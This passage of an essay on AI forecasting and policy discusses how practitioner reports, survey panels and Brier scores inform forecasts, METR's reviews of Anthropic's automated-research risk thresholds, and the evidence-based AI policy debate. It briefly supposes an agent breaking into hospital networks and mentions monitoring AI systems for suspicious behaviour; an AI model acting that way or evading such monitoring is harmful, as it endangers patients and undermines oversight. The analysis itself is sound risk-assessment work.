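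A defender of early action can reply that most of these distortions come from comparing different people at different times. If a forecaster follows the same people and asks them about specific jobs, fashion affects their reports much less.

Waiting for a six-month trial means getting results about a model that its users have probably replaced, since Anthropic alone upgrades its models about once a month. But acting on a false report also does harm, and there are quicker ways to check a report than a trial. METR's examination of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and an engineer can restore the code and rerun a reported job the same afternoon.

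This objection narrows the conclusion but doesn't defeat the argument. A striking report is a good reason to start the fastest check that could settle the matter, and to take only steps that are easy to reverse in the meantime. However, Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so the faster checks may become less informative, and officials would then depend more on what users tell them.

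### What has moved forecasters

Two of the clearest public revisions of 2026 relied on measurements, with users' accounts playing a minor part at most.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. It defines this as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The reasons it lists include a new version of METR's time horizon (a measure of how long a task AI can complete) and results for three newly tested models. Kokotajlo and Lifland had also concluded that the time horizon was now doubling faster than they had thought.

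On LessWrong, the *Q1 2026 timelines update* appears alongside a different kind of evidence, Claude Code's revenue, which passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion nine months after release. Revenue has an advantage over posts because customers who quietly give up on an agent stop paying for it. But revenue also grows when a vendor finds more customers for the same product, or when managers buy licences for fear of falling behind. A forecaster would learn more from the share of customers who renew and how much each one uses the agent.

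Nobody can yet say whether the revision was right, because the milestone hasn't been reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the same question, says Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third contributor to *AI 2027* drifted towards its later dates during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. METR's findings at Anthropic that autumn fit the earlier dates better. But they cover only one company and well-specified tasks, so they don't prove anyone's date right.

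Cotra made the other revision in November. She called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and argued that simple extrapolation from it pointed to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's staff had said that AI made them about 12 times as fast, but she used this only to check a figure of about ten that she had already derived in another way. This is a sensible use of an imprecise number, because if the staff had said 1.5, she would have had a reason to look for a mistake in her model.

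### Making reports useful for forecasts

A forecaster who wants to learn from users should choose a group in advance and keep asking the same people. Suppose 200 engineers report at the end of each month whether an agent completed a job that they had expected to take more than a day and that nobody had to redo. If 20 say yes in January and 40 in June, the share has doubled from 10% to 20%. The forecaster also hears from the 160 who said no in June and probably would not have posted about it online.

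Dropouts can bias the result. If 60 engineers who never had a success leave the panel, the same 20 successes rise to 14% of the remaining panel, and the agent appears to have improved. The forecaster should keep counting the people who leave, or at least ask them one last time. The engineers will also get better at using agents, so a few of them can rerun an old job every quarter with the original instructions to separate the agent's improvement from their own.

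Forecasters should also record their predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made for the year, in game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. For each subject, the author chose one task they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one they put at about 20%. If those probabilities were accurate, we would expect AI to manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. The author scored the list in August with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. A person should make the final scoring decisions, because otherwise AI is judging what AI can do.

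The same method can show whether reports improve a forecast. The forecaster writes down one probability before reading them and another afterwards, and later calculates a penalty for each, known as the Brier score:

penalty = (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose reports raise a forecaster's probability from 20% to 40%. If the event happens, the penalty falls from 0.64 to 0.36. If it doesn't, the penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.16. One question proves little, but after fifty the forecaster can compare the two averages and see whether reading the reports was worth the trouble.

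In the week after 5 November, Scripps News, Bot Mutiny, Cotra, Mowshowitz and Brinsa all passed on METR's assessment that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before, so for a forecaster they count as one source. Once a forecaster has read one of them, Epoch AI's separate analysis, which found an acceleration on three of four measures, adds more than the other four together. But that analysis isn't fully independent of METR's assessment, because METR's main measurement used a version of Epoch AI's index.

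### How much evidence an action needs

Officials can't choose a single standard of proof for everything they might do. Suppose they hear that a new agent can break into hospital networks without human help. They could open an inquiry, require tests before the vendor offers the agent more widely, or restrict the model. An action is worth its cost if

probability that the claim is true × harm the action would then prevent > cost of the action.

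Dividing the cost by the harm prevented gives the lowest probability that justifies each step. With invented figures:

| Action | Cost | Harm prevented if the claim is true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | $1 million | $50 million | 2% |
| Require tests | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Restrict the model | $300 million | $500 million | 60% |

Suppose the officials initially think the claim is 1% likely. An unchecked report with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 would raise that to 1.8%, not quite enough for an inquiry. A checked report with a ratio of 7 would raise it to 6.6%, so they should open one. A second, independent checked report with the same ratio would raise it to 33%, enough to require tests. A third would raise it to 78%, enough to restrict the model. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the officials should stay at 6.6% and continue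 the inquiry.

The table understates the value of inquiries, because they also produce evidence for the later decisions. But a regulator that opens an inquiry whenever a claim reaches 2% probability should expect to find nothing in nearly all of them. A regulator with enough staff for ten inquiries a year would have to rank the claims, and could reasonably start with those that take no more than a day to check.

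A more serious problem is that estimates of the harm are usually guesses too. If somebody persuades officials that the possible harm is a hundred times greater, the probability needed to restrict the model falls from 60% to 0.6%, and a single unchecked story is enough to justify the restriction. Restricting the model on so little evidence may be right when the danger is that large, but it gives a lot of power to whoever describes the worst disaster. Officials therefore need evidence about the size of the harm as well as about what the agent can do.

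The rule also applies to decisions to relax precautions. If an official drops a safety test because users say a model can't do something dangerous, the mistake could do great harm, since a more skilful user might have succeeded.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

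METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes flaws in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who all thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who all thought it was 45%. Five participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, and four changed to "unlikely". The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

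METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five respondents. But following up only the alarming answers can make a survey's results more reassuring even without pressure. Nobody asked the other eleven respondents whether they had been too optimistic about safety. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, an answer option for probabilities below 1%, and a description of how long each person had used the model. These changes would also improve a forecaster's panel.

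METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had considered only the evidence in the report. It still agreed, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. The lack of reports is good evidence to the extent that people would have reported such automation. A university laboratory would very likely have announced that it had automated its research, but somebody automating work on a weapon would not.

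By August Anthropic had better evidence and a different test. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month updates the threshold for the automation of AI research. According to Zinner, a model can meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The company as a whole can also meet it if AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest extended rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

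Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", though SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. Anthropic's private estimate was just under two, and METR's calculation gave 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this, because the uncertainty is too large to meaningfully distinguish 1.97 from 2. If, for illustration, the estimate of 1.97 had a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.6, with equal percentage errors in either direction, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 would be about 46%. The chance of having crossed the threshold is lower, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, and the other conditions must also hold. But readers mainly needed to know how close the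 best guess was to 2, and "not yet by a factor of 2" indicates only which side it fell on.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. It adds that those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. These positions are compatible, since a claim with, for example, a 35% chance of being true is plausible but probably false.

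Whether 35% is enough depends on what action follows. Zinner describes Anthropic's plans for a company at the threshold, which include recording critical development work, looking for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and systematically testing whether its models are safe. In the table above, these measures are closer to requiring tests than to restricting a model. An early warning issued only once a doubling is more likely than not would come late for such measures. The best argument for waiting is that staff may stop taking warnings seriously if several turn out to be false.

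Anthropic changed its position that autumn, telling investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model didn't meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's direction and the second a single model.

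Relying on expectations lets a company act before the evidence is complete, which is the purpose of an early warning, but it also makes the decision harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and forecasts for future models are among the material it had removed from METR's assessment. Anthropic could partly fix this by giving METR a dated forecast now and letting METR publish the result in a year.

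### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same choice with less information. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act on limited evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to reduce the harm. One way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance which evidence will trigger which measures, as Anthropic tried to do with its threshold. Another is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

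Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence leads officials to systematically neglect new or gradual risks in favor of those that are easiest to study. They also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. They think AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to register models and report incidents, and by protecting whistleblowers.

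The historical comparison also has a selection effect. People remember tobacco because the warnings were right, but a fair test would also count the warnings where delaying action did no harm or saved a lot of money. This objection only slightly weakens the case for registration and incident reports, which cost far less than banning a product and so need much less evidence to justify them.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, put more emphasis on basing policy on scientific understanding and systematic analysis, and warn against basing it on hype. A viral post claiming that AI did a year's work in an hour would not meet their standard. But they also want policy to help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, monitoring afterwards, more openness from companies and legal protection for outside researchers.

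The two papers therefore recommend many of the same first steps and differ more in their main concern. Casper and colleagues worry more that officials will do nothing while they wait for proof, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more that officials will write rules based on a poor understanding of the technology. The risk of inaction matters more when deciding whether to investigate a practitioner's report, and the risk of poorly informed rules matters more when someone proposes a burdensome restriction based on a few anecdotes.

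Incident reports would be useful for forecasts or policy only if they could be turned into rates. Companies already know roughly how many jobs their agents run, so a rule could require them to report that number along with the incidents.
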